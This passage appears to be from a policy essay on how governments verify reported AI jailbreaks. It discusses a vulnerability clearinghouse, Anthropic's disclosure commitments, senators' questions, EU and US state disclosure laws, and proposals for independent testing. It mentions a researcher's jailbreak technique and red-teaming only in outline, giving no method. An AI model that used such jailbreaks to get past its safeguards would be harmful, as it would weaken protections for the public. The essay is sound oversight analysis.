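Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks those found and helps to distribute patches. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle, bringing together AI developers and providers of essential services. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government had oversold the programme, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

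Gold Eagle was designed to handle bugs that AI models find in other software, not flaws in the models' own safeguards. If Ines reported her document-forging technique there, nobody would have a patch to distribute, and the order gives no procedure for warning other AI developers. Gold Eagle could probably handle such reports, since many of the right companies already belong to it. But the NSA helps run it, and part of the NSA's job is breaking into foreign computer systems. Researchers may hesitate to give a new technique to an agency that might use it.

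### What Anthropic promised to share

When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, Anthropic made four commitments about working with it:

- **Early access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, selected agencies get both the model and its safeguards before broad release, and Anthropic's staff work alongside the testers.
- **Jailbreak reports.** Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notifies the government and shares its new safeguards for independent testing. It also joins the clearinghouse and shares its reports on attackers before publishing them.
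- **Joint research.** Anthropic sets up teams to work on the government's priorities and provides computing power for its tests.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic works with the government and its competitors on voluntary rules for security and evaluation.

The commitment to share safeguards is the most useful for verification, because it lets government testers run the same attacks with and without a new classifier.

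Under the commitments, Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, has no deadline for reporting them, and doesn't promise that anyone will publish the results. The government could therefore learn much more without the public learning anything new. Anthropic did call for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases.

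### The senators' questions

Five Democratic senators asked for such a process on 3 August. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce and to three White House officials. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), accepts that the government may have had real security concerns about Fable 5. But they argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and they asked nine questions. Several bear directly on how the government verifies a finding:

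- What public standards determine whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
- Can independent experts take part in the government's tests?
- What notice does a company get, and how can it submit technical evidence or appeal?
- How will officials tell isolated jailbreaks from fixable vulnerabilities and from capabilities that create unacceptable risk?
- When officials informally tell a company to change a model, what is their legal authority, and who keeps a record?

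To decide whether an isolated jailbreak justifies restricting a model, officials could first run the same tasks on other available models. If those models do as well, the jailbreak gives an attacker little extra help and doesn't justify a restriction. If they don't, officials could give the developer a short deadline to produce a fix, which independent testers would try to get around by rewording the prompts. Officials would restrict the model only if the technique gave access to something seriously harmful and the fix failed. If Anthropic's own figures are right, the review of Amazon's finding would have ended at the first step.

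The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It is unclear whether they received one. The review rules were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds also pressed the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

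The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord in which the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and bring in independent auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies are due to hire the auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In November ABC News noted that the administration hadn't said how it would check compliance.

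### What the law requires companies to disclose

The binding rules come from the European Union and from American states.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | The code requires it, with exceptions, and the European Commission can carry out its own | Large developers must say how far they used outsiders | Broadly as in California |
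| What the public sees | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Broadly as in California |
| Permitted redactions | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Material that would expose trade secrets or threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect | Broadly as in California |
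| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU has the strongest powers to verify a company's claims. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by red teaming. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the source code. It can fine a company that refuses. The changes the Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly to other parts of the Act, especially the timetable for "high-risk" uses such as hiring.

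The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter protects outside testers better than any of the other rules here. Signatories agree to give suitable evaluators free access to their riskier models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

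If Ines qualified as one of these evaluators, she could usually publish about six weeks after reporting her technique. The bounty programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI for biological jailbreaks have no such deadline. It is unclear whether their participants count as independent evaluators under the code. If they do, a permanent ban on disclosure is hard to reconcile with the code.

California's SB 53 governs what companies say about themselves. A large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by saying it used none. The law is better on redactions, since it requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 doesn't cover METR's own reports on Anthropic, but METR negotiated a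 similar right to tell readers about redactions in them.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that invented a favourable government test result for its safeguards could break this rule. That is some reason to believe Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict, although the rule wouldn't stop a company from quoting the most flattering sentence in a long report.

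New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The main difference in incident reporting is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and generally 15 days in California. A jailbreak wouldn't usually count as a critical safety incident. California's definition covers events such as injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a developer losing control of a model, so Amazon's finding would probably not have required a report.

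None of these laws requires a developer to publish a replication of a reported jailbreak, or even the jailbreak's success rate. The EU's code goes furthest by limiting how long a company can stop an outside tester from disclosing findings.

Federal pre-emption could remove the American rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has sought a national framework to override those laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the June order does not address pre-emption. In any case, an executive order can't override a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California and Illinois have continued to pass laws on AI auditing.

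### Whether to trust the government's word

A government agency has advantages that private auditors lack. Its staff can compare a jailbreak with classified intelligence about what attackers already know, and it doesn't need fees from the company it tests. Some governments can also compel access. The EU already can, but in the United States cooperation is voluntary under the June order. American officials could therefore stop the sale of Fable 5 abroad more easily than they could make Anthropic submit to a test.

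But a government is rarely neutral. The US government buys AI models, regulates their export and wants American companies to beat Chinese ones. CAISI acts as the industry's main point of contact with the government and is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls. It has little protection from political pressure. In April its new director lost the job within days of starting, and his replacement stayed only a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

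None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result, but outsiders can't rule that out when an agency publishes only a verdict or lets a company announce one. Supporters of the White House arrangement argue that it could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs, but neither would make its findings easier to check.

Another weakness is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They could catch technical mistakes but would be less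 useful against political pressure, because the Defense Department pays for many of them and also uses AI models.

An appeal procedure would help more with that problem. Tech Policy Press points out that secret decisions are hard to contest, and companies have few legal ways to contest them. The June order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. The 2018 law behind most export controls exempts those controls from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. In the EU, the Commission must hear a company's side before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

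A full appeal would be too slow if attackers were already using a dangerous jailbreak. The law could instead let officials restrict a model immediately, provided the order expired after, say, seven days unless a panel of cleared experts had reproduced the finding. The company would see the evidence on the first day and could submit its own tests. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and it is still unclear which officials had read Amazon's report when the controls began.

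Inspectors could establish such facts afterwards. Federal departments have inspectors general who investigate them from within, and Congress has the GAO, whose staff have already tested chatbots. An inspector with the right clearance could report whether officials had read the evidence, whether anyone had repeated the test and whether they had compared other models. The report would fit on a page and wouldn't reveal the technique.

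Joint tests by several countries would make it harder for any one government to suppress or exaggerate a result. If American officials stop CAISI from publishing, UK AISI may still be able to, depending on what the two have agreed. But if both institutes run the same tasks, both will miss any flaw in those tasks, so each should write its own tasks and publish a commitment to its results before seeing the other's. A third institute with different political interests, such as Singapore's, would add more independence than a second close ally.

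The Commerce Department could also give partner institutes standing permission to keep testing any model it restricts, so that a future dispute doesn't shut UK AISI out as the one in June did.
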